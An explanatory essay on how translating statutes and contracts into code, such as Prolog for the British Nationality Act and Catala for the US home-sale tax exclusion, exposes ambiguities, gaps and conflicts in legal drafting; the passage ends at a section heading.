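# Translating statutes and contracts into code to find hidden ambiguity

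## Why writing a rule as a program exposes what its words leave open

Governments and companies use software to apply a good deal of law. It works out how much tax a household owes, whether a family qualifies for a housing benefit, what a civil servant earns and how many seats a party has won. To write each of these programs, somebody had to translate a legal text written in ordinary language. Formalization means rewriting such a text in a language with exact rules of meaning, such as a logic or a programming language. People have hoped since at least 1956 that formalization could improve the law as well as automate it. That year, the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from legal texts, according to *Catala*, a paper on a programming language for statutes (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021).

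Someone who writes a rule as a program has to decide which facts go in, which conditions apply to them, in what order the steps run and what comes out in every case. Prose doesn't require these decisions, so a committee can read, amend and pass the sentence "A passenger over 65 and disabled or unemployed travels free" without anyone deciding whether an unemployed 30-year-old has to buy a ticket.

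### Reading without choosing

Readers sometimes seem to leave an ambiguity unresolved until a question requires them to settle it. In an experiment by Swets and colleagues, which Tan and Foltz (2020) describe in *Task Sensitivity in L2 English Speakers' Syntactic Processing*, people read sentences such as "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated." Some participants then had to say whether the princess had scratched herself, while others answered only easier questions such as "Was anyone humiliated?" Those who expected easy questions read the ambiguous sentences at least as fast as versions in which "himself" or "herself" settled who had scratched. Those who got the harder question took longer to answer it after an ambiguous sentence than after a clear one, which suggests that they had put off the decision until then. Tan and Foltz ran a similar test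 on 27 native speakers of English and 28 native speakers of Chinese, and the type of question again affected how both groups read.

Another explanation for the reading speeds is that people may pick one of the two women at once and never meet a word that contradicts the choice. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a drafter, because readers miss the second meaning either way. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, call this "unconscious disambiguation", in which the reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Their handbook covers contracts and software specifications together because ambiguity does the same damage in both. Two programmers whose code has to fit together, or two companies performing a contract, can act on different readings while each is confident of having followed the document.

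People also overestimate how many others read a text as they do. For *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) gave 1,380 people short stories about insurance claims. In one story, Tom's policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drives the waves of a lake into his house. Participants judged whether the policy covered the loss and then estimated how many of 100 people would agree with them. On the stories designed to allow two readings, they overestimated agreement by about 15 percentage points on average. The researchers showed the same bias, since only 72 percent of the answers were "no" on stories they had thought plainly outside the policy. *False consensus bias in contract interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) had reported this tendency among judges as well as laypeople, though with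 only four test stories. If it also holds in legislatures and boardrooms, the fact that many people approved a text is weak evidence that they all understood it as the same rule.

### What can be wrong with a text

A text has an *ambiguity* when it has two or more readings that give different results in at least one case. For example, "over 65" can mean past the 65th birthday or at least 66 years old. A passenger aged 65 and three months is over 65 under the first reading but not under the second.

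*Vagueness*, which lawyers also call open texture, is the lack of a sharp boundary. Two people can agree entirely on what "The carrier refunds the fare within a reasonable time" means and still not know whether five weeks is too long.

A *gap* is a case for which the text gives no result. For example, the rule "Households earning less than $10,000 pay 10 percent and households earning more than $10,000 pay 20 percent" sets no rate for a household that earns exactly $10,000.

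A *conflict* is a case where the text gives two incompatible results. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a toy income tax as an example. The standard rate is 20 percent, but people with low incomes pay 10 percent and families with three or more children pay 15 percent, so both reduced rates apply to a low-income family with three children.

*Order ambiguity* arises when a text prescribes operations without specifying their order, and the order changes the result. "Reduce the allowance by 10 percent and by $100" turns $1,000 into $800 if the percentage comes off first and into $810 if the $100 comes off first. This kind of ambiguity deserves its own name because each operation is clear by itself, so a reader who checks the words one at a time finds nothing wrong.

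Other writers use these terms more loosely. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, note that other researchers have written about much the same thing under the names vagueness, specificity and concreteness. Ambiguity and vagueness are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. A drafter can remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading, but a vague term stays vague even after everyone agrees which meaning is intended.

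Drafters also often want the vagueness. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, contrasts the deliberate looseness of "within a reasonable time" with a defect that the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky found in the American tax code. The code puts a limit of $1 million on "acquisition indebtedness", and its drafting does not settle whether the definition of "home equity indebtedness" includes that limit. Nobody gains flexibility from that. Either the limit applies or it does not. (Whether official code should ever replace deliberately vague terms is a separate dispute.)

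### The fare rule as two formulas

Let A stand for "the passenger is over 65", D for "the passenger is disabled" and U for "the passenger is unemployed". The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or", including the case where both hold. The fare rule then has two groupings:

A ∧ (D ∨ U)

(A ∧ D) ∨ U

Under the upper formula, only people over 65 can travel free, and they must also be disabled or unemployed. Under the lower one, disabled people over 65 travel free, and so does anyone without a job. Three yes-or-no facts make eight possible passengers:

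| Over 65 | Disabled | Unemployed | A ∧ (D ∨ U) | (A ∧ D) ∨ U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | free | free |
| yes | yes | no | free | free |
| yes | no | yes | free | free |
| yes | no | no | pays | pays |
| no | yes | yes | **pays** | **free** |
| no | yes | no | pays | pays |
| no | no | yes | **pays** | **free** |
| no | no | no | pays | pays |

The readings differ for exactly two passengers, both unemployed and not over 65. If A is true, both formulas reduce to D ∨ U. If A is false, the upper formula is false and the lower one reduces to U, so the two differ only when U is true.

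An unemployed 30-year-old is therefore a *distinguishing case*, a concrete input on which two readings of the same text give different results. Such a case is useful because whoever wrote the rule can resolve it without using formal logic. Any transport official can answer "Does this woman pay?", and the answer shows which formula to use. Both readings give the same result for the other six passengers, and a tester who tried the rule only on people over 65 would conclude that it was clear.

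Dong and colleagues use the same idea to measure ambiguity. Raters judge whether a policy permits each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. The policy's score is the average over all cases. If half the raters took each reading of the fare rule, two of the eight passengers would score 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.25. Without those two passengers, the score would be 0, so the measure depends on a good choice of cases. It also mixes ambiguity with vagueness, since raters who all hesitate produce the same high score as raters who firmly disagree.

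Their experiments support working through cases, rather than judging the wording alone, as a way to assess ambiguity. On 20 university speech policies, ambiguity scores from language models acting as raters had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with scores from human raters. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was matched the human scores much less closely.

*Law Smells* (Coupette, Hartung and colleagues, 2021), a study of warning signs in legal drafting, cites O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy, in which delivery drivers in Maine claimed overtime pay. A state law exempted "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain foods from the overtime rules. The drivers distributed the goods but did not pack them, so their claim depended on whether "distribution" was a separate exempt activity or only a purpose of the packing. The appeal court's opinion begins, "For want of a comma, we have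 this case." Coupette and colleagues suggest that statutes use brackets to show which words belong together, as formulas do.

Code forces a choice between readings of the fare rule, but a programmer can make that choice without noticing. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so someone who types the conditions in the order of the sentence, without brackets, gets the lower formula, which gives free travel to every unemployed person. No error message appears. Berry (2007) makes the general point in *Requirements Engineering*, a set of lecture slides, that the person who formalizes an idea may misunderstand what its author meant and carry the misunderstanding into the formal version.

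### How a defect comes to light

Writing a rule as a program exposes ambiguity most directly when the translator gets stuck and has to ask what the rule means. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, a 2024 paper that encodes rules for allocating school places, reports that translating ambiguous or discretionary terms required an expert to specify a single interpretation. Merigoux and colleagues heard much the same in interviews at a French administration, where lawyers are supposed to write a detailed specification for programmers to code. In practice, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers because the specification turns out to be insufficient or ambiguous. Some languages allow more than one answer. Grimmelmann notes that s(LAW) can generate several, depending on how one resolves the ambiguity. But someone must already have noticed the different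 readings to write them down.

Software can also find these conflicts. Catala uses default logic, in which a general rule holds unless a listed exception applies. A Catala program stops with an error if two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, even if both give the same result, so its test is slightly stricter than the definition of conflict above. CUTECat, the tool by Goutagny and colleagues, searches for inputs that trigger such errors. It runs the program on one set of facts, records the conditions that held along the way, reverses one of them, and uses a solver to find new facts that fit. It repeats this until it has covered every path or run out of time. In the toy tax, it would find the poor family with three children. When the researchers planted faults in 20 copies of a program for French housing benefits, the tool found all 20, though these were the kinds of faults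 it looks for, such as missing or duplicated exceptions.

CUTECat would find nothing wrong with either of the two formulas for the fare rule, because each gives exactly one result for each of the eight passengers, with no gaps or conflicts. The ambiguity was about which formula to use, and the programmer hid it by writing down only one.

Having two people code the rule independently helps catch that sort of defect. If they choose different groupings, running both programs on all eight passengers automatically identifies the ones they treat differently. The method fails when both people settle on the same first meaning, and the research on readers gives some reason to fear that they will.

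One can compare a program's output with what the authorities do. After coding the French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues compared their program with OpenFisca, the open-source software behind an official benefits simulator, and found that the two differed on families in the overseas territories with one child.

### Defective text, buggy software or mistaken translation

A discrepancy alone does not show that the law is unclear. Suppose a transport company's ticket machine charges the unemployed 30-year-old and a new program lets her travel free. The text may be ambiguous, the machine may have a bug, or whoever wrote the new program may have misread a clear rule. Similarly, when two definitions apply at once in a Catala program, Merigoux and colleagues take it as a sign of "either programmer error, or a fatal flaw in the law", and the error message alone does not show which.

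When two programs give different results for the same case, rereading the rule with that case in mind can show whether the text or a coder is at fault. The text is defective if a competent reader can defend both results from it, but if the wording supports only one result, whoever coded the other made a mistake. For example, if the company's rule had been "A passenger over 65 who is disabled or unemployed travels free", a program that gave free travel to every unemployed person would be wrong, because the rule would cover only passengers over 65.

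The OpenFisca discrepancy was of this simpler sort. OpenFisca had left out an article of the French Social Security Code that lifts the income cap for those overseas families, and its maintainers corrected the program. Nothing was wrong with the law. By contrast, CUTECat found a conflict in the housing benefit rules over tenants who share a bedroom, which Merigoux had earlier found by hand. The administrations Merigoux consulted thought the case unlikely and gave no interpretation, so the question stayed open.

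Another document may already settle what a rule's words leave open. The American tax statute on home sales uses the phrase "2 years" without giving the length of a year in days, but a regulation sets it at 365. A translator who had only the statute would report an ambiguity that the regulation had already resolved.

### Law that computes and law that judges

This works best where a legal text already resembles a calculation. Merigoux and colleagues list taxes, family benefits, pensions, monetary penalties and billing contracts, where the law roughly defines a function from facts to outcomes. Time limits and the allocation of parliamentary seats also fit this description. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) calls such texts "computable" and argues that they should have the precision of mathematics. Its example is the European Union's rules on truck and bus drivers' hours. Grimmelmann's criteria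 are a little broader: the field uses firm rules rather than open standards, the people in it value clarity highly, and its documents repeat the same structures. Wills, licences and many commercial contracts also meet these criteria.

A person has to decide questions such as whether a defendant is guilty, whether a driver took reasonable care or which home is best for a child, and a program can then record the answers.

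A single sentence can contain both terms that a program can calculate and terms that need human judgment. In the fare rule, a program can calculate whether a passenger is "over 65" once someone has decided what that means, but "disabled" may call for a medical assessment. The program takes it as a yes-or-no input from a doctor or an official. Writing the rule as formulas exposes the ambiguity of "and" and "or" but leaves "disabled" as vague as it was.

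## The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In *Symbolic Logic*, Layman Allen (1957) blamed a good deal of litigation on ambiguities that drafters had accidentally left in statutes, contracts and wills. To prevent them, he proposed a layout halfway between prose and logical notation. The drafter breaks a sentence into its component statements, arranges them as conditions and results, and marks each link with one of six connectives: "and", "not", "if", "if and only if", "one or the other but not both", and "one or the other or both".

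Allen considered the difference between "if" and "if and only if" one of the ambiguities that drafters most often overlook. His example is section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model statute, under which a seller may cancel a sale if the goods are still undelivered, the buyer has defaulted and the seller gives notice. Each condition may be indispensable, or there may be ways to cancel without it, so the section has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. A seller who never gives notice can't cancel if notice is indispensable, but otherwise may have a right to cancel under another provision. Allen preferred to read notice as not indispensable because section 61 of the same statute seems to offer another way to cancel.

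Some charities lost a legacy because of the word "or" in Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson, which the House of Lords decided in 1944. A man had left money to whatever "charitable or benevolent" objects his executors might select. English law let executors choose among charities, but not from any wider group of causes. Most of the judges read "or" as separating two alternatives, so the executors could have picked a cause that was benevolent but not charitable, and the gift was void. The gift would have been valid if "or" had meant "and" or "that is to say". Allen had little doubt that a drafter who had to choose a connective would have chosen one of those two. That seems optimistic, because a drafter who didn't know the rule about executors could have picked "one or the other or both", which would have removed the ambiguity but left the gift void.

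"And" can make a sentence ambiguous when it has several conditions and several results. "A tenant who gives notice and pays the rent may leave and recover the deposit" could mean that the tenant must meet both conditions to get either result, or that giving notice allows the tenant to leave and paying the rent allows the tenant to recover the deposit. Allen counted no fewer than twenty pairs of simpler rules that a sentence of this shape could stand for. He had no separate symbol for "unless", so someone using his layout would have to decide whether "Q unless R" means only that Q follows when R is false, or also that Q fails when R is true.

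The layout could also expose gaps. The criminal law scholar Jerome Hall had proposed a new insanity test in which a jury would decide whether the defendant could understand the physical nature of the act and whether they could realize that it was wrong. When Allen broke the test into its parts, he found that it had no rule for deciding from those two answers whether the defendant had committed a crime.

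Allen kept a lower-case "or" and a plain "if" so that legislatures could deliberately leave a point ambiguous for the courts to decide. He accepted that judges would go on making some law, because many statutes need general wording, and he wanted to reduce only the lawmaking that results from bad drafting. He had no rule for how finely to break up a sentence and left that to the drafter's judgment.

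### Section 1(1) as a rule

Kowalski, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, credits Allen with the idea of using logic in drafting and says that a 1980s project gave it a boost. In that project, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could run (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). The Act had come into force on 1 January 1983 and created several new and controversial classes of citizenship. It was fairly self-contained, and when the work began that summer there was no case law to take into account.

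A logic program is a list of rules of the form "A if B and C", each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. A rule with no conditions is a fact, such as "William is the father of Peter". The team used Prolog, a programming language that works backwards from a question. To find out whether A holds, it looks for rules whose conclusion is A, then tries to establish their conditions using other rules, stored facts or answers from the user. The Act suited this treatment because its English already resembles a set of conditional rules, as Kowalski (2011) observed in *How to become a British Citizen*.

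Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In slightly simplified wording, the team's rules for this come to the following:

```
C acquires citizenship on day D under section 1(1) if
    C's place of birth is in the UK
    and C's date of birth is D
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
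    and P is a parent of C
    and P qualifies on day D

P qualifies on day D if P is a British citizen on day D
P qualifies on day D if P is settled in the UK on day D
```

Each letter can stand for any person or day, but it has the same value throughout a rule. D therefore ties the parent's status to the day the child was born, as "at the time of birth" does in the prose. The third condition includes 1 January because the Act elsewhere defines "after commencement" to include that day. Two further rules state that a mother is a parent and that a father is a parent. The "or" between citizenship and settlement becomes two rules with the same conclusion, so a parent can meet either test or both.

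In the first version, the conclusion was only that the person "is a British citizen", with no date or section number. Then the team reached section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens later if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). To apply it, the program needs a record of the subsection under which a person became a citizen, and a fuller treatment of time. But the Act doesn't specify when citizenship under section 1(1) begins. The team assumed that it begins at birth, and described this as their own assumption.

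Acquiring citizenship on one day doesn't prove that someone has it on another, so "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" includes a separate rule for this. Under that rule, a person is a citizen on a given day if they are alive, acquired citizenship on or before that day and have not lost it since by renouncing it or being deprived of it.

Sergot and colleagues use the program to determine whether Peter, an invented person born in the UK on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter needs a qualifying parent, so the user names his father, William, who was born in 1952. William was born too early to qualify under section 1(1), but he qualifies under section 11(1), which gave citizenship to people who had been citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies just before commencement and had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user confirms that William met both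 conditions, and the program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The right of abode is a single yes-or-no question in this dialogue, although answering it properly may require an expert in the 1971 Act.

### "Unless the contrary is shown"

Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as having been born there after commencement, to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown".

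Prolog handles "not" by a method called *negation as failure*: "not Q" counts as true when every way of proving Q fails. The method is sound where the program has complete information, so that anything it cannot prove really is false. It suits exceptions. Section 11(2) excludes certain people from citizenship under section 11(1), and it's reasonable to treat somebody as not excluded if no rule excludes them. (The default logic that Merigoux and colleagues built into Catala follows the same pattern.)

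When a program's information is incomplete, negation as failure also turns "if" into "only if", which settles Allen's question without anyone having considered it. A program that contained only section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act would answer "no" to a seller who asked whether they could cancel without notice, even though section 61 might allow it. Sergot and colleagues gave a similar warning about ways of becoming British that lie outside the Act.

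The rule for abandoned infants is harder because it contains two negatives. An infant is a citizen if it is *not* shown that the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent. If both negatives have their ordinary logical meaning, they cancel out, and someone has to prove that a parent qualifies. Nobody can prove this when both parents are unknown, so the rule doesn't make the infant a citizen, even though it was meant for exactly this case.

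Treating both negatives as failure to prove gives the same bad result:

1. The program looks for a qualifying parent and finds none.
2. It therefore accepts "not born to a qualifying parent" as true.
3. The contrary now counts as shown, and the baby is not a citizen.

The intended reading needs one negative of each kind, because the program should fail to prove that the parents really don't qualify. Missing information about them should not count as proof. Prolog had no direct way to state that the parents really don't qualify, so the team wrote a positive test, under which the contrary is shown if the father and the mother are both known and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the test fails and the baby is a citizen.

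To prove that a known parent was not a citizen, the program would have had to rule out every route to citizenship in the Act. There were too many routes, so it prompted the user for the answer instead. Sergot and colleagues called this "not entirely satisfactory", though good enough for most practical purposes.

Even the corrected rule doesn't fully capture what "shown" means in law, where a person shows something by presenting evidence to an official or a court that applies a standard of proof. The program treats the contrary as not shown if it searches the rules and the user's answers and fails to prove it. Section 1(2) doesn't specify who must show the contrary, to whom or by when.

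The missing time limit can change the result. Suppose a woman who was found as a newborn in 1983 has a child in the UK in 2005, and her parents come forward in 2006 and turn out not to qualify. Once a user enters that fact, the program no longer counts her as a citizen under section 1(2) on any date, including the day her child was born, so the child may not be a citizen either. Another reader could say that the presumption settled her status in 1983 and the evidence came too late to change it. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act made no provision for new information overturning an earlier conclusion, and they thought the drafters had not anticipated this.

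The team also had to decide when such an infant becomes a citizen. Since the Act treats the infant as meeting section 1(1), the consistent answer would be the day of birth. The team used the day of discovery because the date of birth may be unknown, and admitted this was only an approximation.

### Five hundred rules

Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote about 500 rules in July and August 1983 without help from a legal expert, covering roughly 50 of the Act's 73 pages. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. When the team published in 1986, they had not run the full set and had tried the working part on only a limited number of cases. Most of what they learned about the text must therefore have come from writing the rules rather than running them.

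The team revised the rules by trial and error as later sections of the Act required changes to rules they had already written. Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, needed only a few extra rules. Section 50(9), which treats a man as the father of only his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all of hers, also needed only a small change. But section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry after the birth, so whether a man is a child's father can depend on the date. The team had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on this date" in every rule that used it. Once there were hundreds of rules, they wrote, whether a change was easy or hard was "largely a matter of luck".

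The Act settled the meaning of "father" 49 sections after first using the word, so the word was not ambiguous and the early rules were mistranslations.

Other phrases did need interpretation. One provision refers to a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died". It isn't obvious what else to hold fixed when imagining the person still alive. Sergot and colleagues decided that the drafters had only wanted to avoid repeating a long list of conditions, so they wrote out those conditions as extra rules for people who had died before commencement. They found it harder to work out the drafters' intention than to code it.

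Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. This power was simpler to encode than it looked. The team wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to extend it. They left vague terms such as "good character" undefined, so the program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

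*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026), a study of the Italian electoral law, cites the project as an early demonstration that translating a statute into code reveals hidden imprecision. The original article, however, reports that the team found fewer imprecisions than they had expected and usually had little difficulty identifying the intended meaning.

That could mean the Act was well drafted, or that Sadri, working alone, missed some alternative interpretations. The project had no independent translation to check hers against. Officials who had helped to draft the Act did see a demonstration in January 1984, and remarked that such a program could help people draft rules as well as apply them.

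### Leith's objection

Philip Leith had grown sceptical of legal expert systems after beginning a doctorate on them in a computer science department. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he accused the Imperial College team of having "a muddled view of the legal process". He argued that courts can read a statute's words in different ways and find exceptions that nobody wrote down, so the words alone are not clear rules. If so, a programmer has to interpret the Act to encode it, and Sadri was doing this when she made citizenship begin at birth. By Leith's account, the paper was so fierce that the journal publishing it felt the need to distance itself.

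In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) also attacks the rule for section 1(1) on logical grounds. He cites philosophers who deny that "if" means the same in formal logic as in English. Their best-known complaint is that formal logic counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. This complaint matters little here, because a Prolog rule with a false condition produces no conclusion.

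Leith's point about interpretation is stronger, and the team's own article supports it. The team had to choose when citizenship began, how to treat abandoned infants and how the rules applied to people who had died. A court could reject any of these choices, and the program would then be wrong about the law however closely it followed the text. But the team stated its choices openly, and a lawyer who disagreed could find the relevant rule and change it. A list of the points that the translator had to interpret is also useful to someone looking for ambiguity, so Leith's objection counts more against using such a program to decide people's cases than against using it to find ambiguity.

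Sergot and colleagues had partly answered Leith in advance. They wrote that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, which they considered much harder, and wanted only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. Sergot later replied in an essay about Kowalski. According to Leith, Sergot found him wrong on most or all counts.

Kowalski and Sergot nevertheless moved closer to his view of interpretation. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), they distinguished programs that contain one fixed reading of a text, like the nationality program, from programs that contain several readings, which may conflict. They thought that programs with a single reading could help with the routine administration of complicated law, but they preferred programs with several for testing proposed legislation or advising citizens.

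## The American home-sale tax exclusion written in Catala

When Sergot and colleagues coded the nationality act, a late section could force them to change rules they had already written. Readers of tax statutes have the same problem within a single page. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for such texts. Their main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which determines how much of the profit from selling a home is exempt from income tax. A lawyer who worked with them considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code.

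### Paragraphs that change earlier paragraphs

Under the general rule in subsection (a), the gain is free of income tax if, during the five years before the sale, the taxpayer owned the property and used it as a principal residence for periods totaling at least two years. Subsection (a) itself sets no limit on the amount of gain that can be excluded.

Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exclusion at $250,000. A single seller who meets the two-year tests and has a gain of $300,000 excludes $250,000 and pays tax on the other $50,000.

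Paragraph (b)(2)(A) replaces the "$250,000" in (b)(1) with "$500,000" for some married couples who file a joint return. At least one spouse must meet the ownership test, both must meet the use test, and the later paragraph (b)(3) must not rule out either of them. Suppose Ana has owned and lived in a house for six years, her husband Ben moved in three years ago, and they sell it at a gain of $600,000. Ben doesn't own the house, but one owner is enough, so they exclude $500,000 and pay tax on $100,000.

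A couple who don't meet these conditions fall under (b)(2)(B). Their limit is the sum of the (b)(1) limits each would have if they had never married, except that both count as owners for as long as either one owned the house. If Ben had moved in only a year ago, his limit would be zero and Ana's would be $250,000, so together they could exclude $250,000.

The Treasury's regulation on these caps, *Limitations* in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), shows that the exclusion must be calculated separately for each house. In one example, a husband and wife each sell a home they owned before the marriage, with a gain of $200,000 on his and $300,000 on hers. Two limits of $250,000 would cover the combined gain, but the wife can't use the $50,000 left over from her husband's limit, so the couple pay tax on $50,000 of her gain.

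Paragraph (b)(3) cancels subsection (a) altogether for anyone who used the exclusion on another sale in the previous two years. Paragraph (b)(4) then raises the cap to $500,000 for a widow or widower who sells within two years of the spouse's death, if the couple met the conditions of (b)(2)(A) immediately before the death. To apply it, the reader has to go through (b)(2)(A) again as of an earlier date. (A death on 29 February creates a further problem, because two years later there is no such day.)

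The Treasury issued its regulation in 2002, before Congress added (b)(4). The regulation still includes an example in which a widow sells less than a year after her husband's death, makes a gain of $350,000 and can exclude only $250,000 because she now files as a single person. On the same facts today, (b)(4) would make the whole gain tax-free. If a programmer used the regulation's examples as test cases, a correct program would fail this one.

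### Lawsky's case for default logic

*A Logic for Statutes* (Lawsky 2018) argues that standard formal logic is not the best model for reasoning from statutes like this. In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added, but under section 121 it may not. Ana's six years in the house make her gain tax-free under (a), but if we then learn that she excluded the gain on a flat last year, (b)(3) removes the exclusion.

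Standard logic can handle this if somebody writes every exception into the general rule, so that (a) applies only when there was no other recent sale, and so on. The rule then grows whenever Congress adds an exception, and it soon stops resembling the statute. Default logic lets the general rule stay as short as it is in the statute. A reasoner draws the conclusion provisionally and withdraws it if an exception applies.

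Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In a 2024 review of Lawsky's work for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Grimmelmann gives the example of interest payments. Interest is deductible unless it is personal, but mortgage interest is deductible even when it is personal. According to Grimmelmann, default logic is no more powerful than standard logic, but its steps match those of a lawyer working through the clauses.

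Lawsky's argument concerns the reasoning that remains after people have resolved a statute's ambiguities and settled what its terms mean. Default logic can record that one paragraph is an exception to another, but someone still has to decide that it is.

### How Catala evaluates a rule

Below are (b)(1) and (b)(2)(A) in Catala, with simplified names and with notes after the # signs:

```
# (b)(1): the general cap
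definition cap equals $250,000

# (b)(2)(A): the couples who get the higher cap
rule couple_qualifies under condition
    joint_return
    and (ana_owned_2_years or ben_owned_2_years)      # "either"
    and (ana_lived_2_years and ben_lived_2_years)     # "both"
    and not (ana_sold_recently or ben_sold_recently)  # "neither"
consequence fulfilled

# (b)(2)(A): the higher cap replaces the general one
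exception definition cap
    under condition couple_qualifies
    consequence equals $500,000
```

A `definition` gives something a value, and a `rule` makes a yes-or-no condition true. The word `exception` ranks the $500,000 cap above the $250,000 one. When the program needs the cap, it looks at the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value. Ana and Ben get $500,000.
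- If no exception applies, the program falls back on the general rule. A single seller gets $250,000.
- If two or more exceptions apply and neither outranks the other, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If no exception applies and the general rule has a condition that is false, the result is empty.

An empty result is often harmless. For example, an exception whose condition is false gives an empty result, and the program moves on to the rule above it. But if the program reaches the top without finding a value, it stops, and the programmer has found a gap. This would happen with the tax rule that has no rate for a household earning exactly $10,000.

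Catala can't find gaps of this kind in yes-or-no conditions, because it treats every condition as false until a rule makes it true. Merigoux and colleagues chose this default because they think the law works the same way. It resembles Prolog's negation as failure and has the same drawback. If the drafters of a benefit forgot to include a group in the list of who is eligible, the program would treat that group as ineligible and give no warning.

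A conflict can also stay hidden for a long time. If the programmer forgot the word `exception` in the fragment above, Catala would accept the program and single sellers would get the right answer. The program would stop only when somebody entered a couple like Ana and Ben, for whom both definitions of the cap apply.

An early version of Catala compared the priorities of rules while the program ran, as the most general form of default logic allows. The designers found this nearly impossible to explain and saw no statute that needed it. Programmers now fix the priorities in the code, where a lawyer can read them.

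### Code beside the statute, lawyer beside the programmer

A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each paragraph directly below it. The programmer can write an exception where the statute puts it, even if the exception changes a rule from several pages earlier, because Catala determines the order of calculation. The layout lets a lawyer compare one paragraph with a few lines of code. If Congress amends the paragraph, a programmer can see where to start updating the code.

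Later paragraphs of the statute can still require new structure in the code. The team wrote (a) and (b)(1) for one taxpayer. For (b)(2), they had to add a separate unit of code for a tax return, which may cover two people. For (b)(2)(B), they had to add another that repeats the calculation for each spouse as if that spouse were single.

Merigoux and colleagues have a programmer write the Catala code while a lawyer alongside reviews it, so the programmer can ask about a doubtful point at once instead of guessing. Subsection (a) alone raised several such points. For example, the statute doesn't specify whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must overlap. Someone who rents a flat for two years, buys it, moves out the same day and sells it two years later has used and owned it for two years each, but never at the same time. The team understood (a) to allow this, so the program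 counts periods of ownership and use separately.

The law also does not specify how to round an amount to whole cents, Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, told Communications of the ACM. He recalled debating one fine point of section 121 with Lawsky for hours. "Gosh, I thought I knew this text well," said Lawsky, who teaches it every year.

In four two-hour sessions, the programmers and tax lawyers translated (a) through (b)(4), about 15 percent of the section, into around 350 lines, including the statutory text. At that speed, the whole section would take more than 50 hours. The team expected the rest to be easier because they thought the complicated exceptions were in (a) and (b) and the remainder was a "long tail of special cases."

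### The problem in subsection (c)

Subsection (c), one of those remaining, turned out to contain a serious defect. It exempts people who have to sell early because of a new job, their health or unforeseen circumstances from the two-year tests, but reduces their cap in proportion to how much of the two years they completed. A single person who owned and lived in a home for one year can exclude up to half of $250,000. The cap being reduced is the one in (b)(1) or (b)(2), "whichever is applicable", but it's unclear which one applies to some couples.

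*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) uses a test case based on Lawsky's work. A husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry on 15 January 1999, and exactly a year later they sell because her place of work has changed. If each spouse has a separate cap, his is the full $250,000 and hers is half that, for a total of $375,000. According to the paper, they can exclude $500,000 if they have one joint cap.

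The $500,000 figure depends on measuring the joint cap by the husband's time in the house, which was more than two years. The cap would be $250,000 if it were measured by the wife's single year. The statute refers only to the time of "the taxpayer", so the joint reading seems to contain a second ambiguity. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, says that separate caps usually favour the taxpayer, which fits the lower figure better.

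Lawyers have conventions for reconciling provisions that clash, such as preferring a later statute to an earlier one and a specific rule to a general one. Marks explains that neither convention helps here, because Congress enacted the provisions together and at the same level of detail. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) settled the matter in favour of separate caps.

Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, established the inconsistency partly with an automated theorem prover, a program that can search for facts satisfying a set of formulas. She encoded both readings and used the prover to find periods of ownership and use, earlier sales and a gain for which they gave different results. A tax scholar had already noticed that there were two readings before the prover searched for these cases.

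She also argues that programmers should not resolve such inconsistencies, because only Congress, the courts and the agencies have the authority to do so. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a programmer using that logic has to pick one reading to get a working program. In Catala, a programmer can enter both readings as exceptions without ranking them. The program then stops with a conflict error for the couple in the example but works for everyone else.

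Marks supports using Catala while a bill is still in draft, but points out that Congress often amends a few words of an existing section. To test the amendment, somebody would first need that section, and perhaps others connected to it, in Catala.

### Eighteen law students and a planted bug

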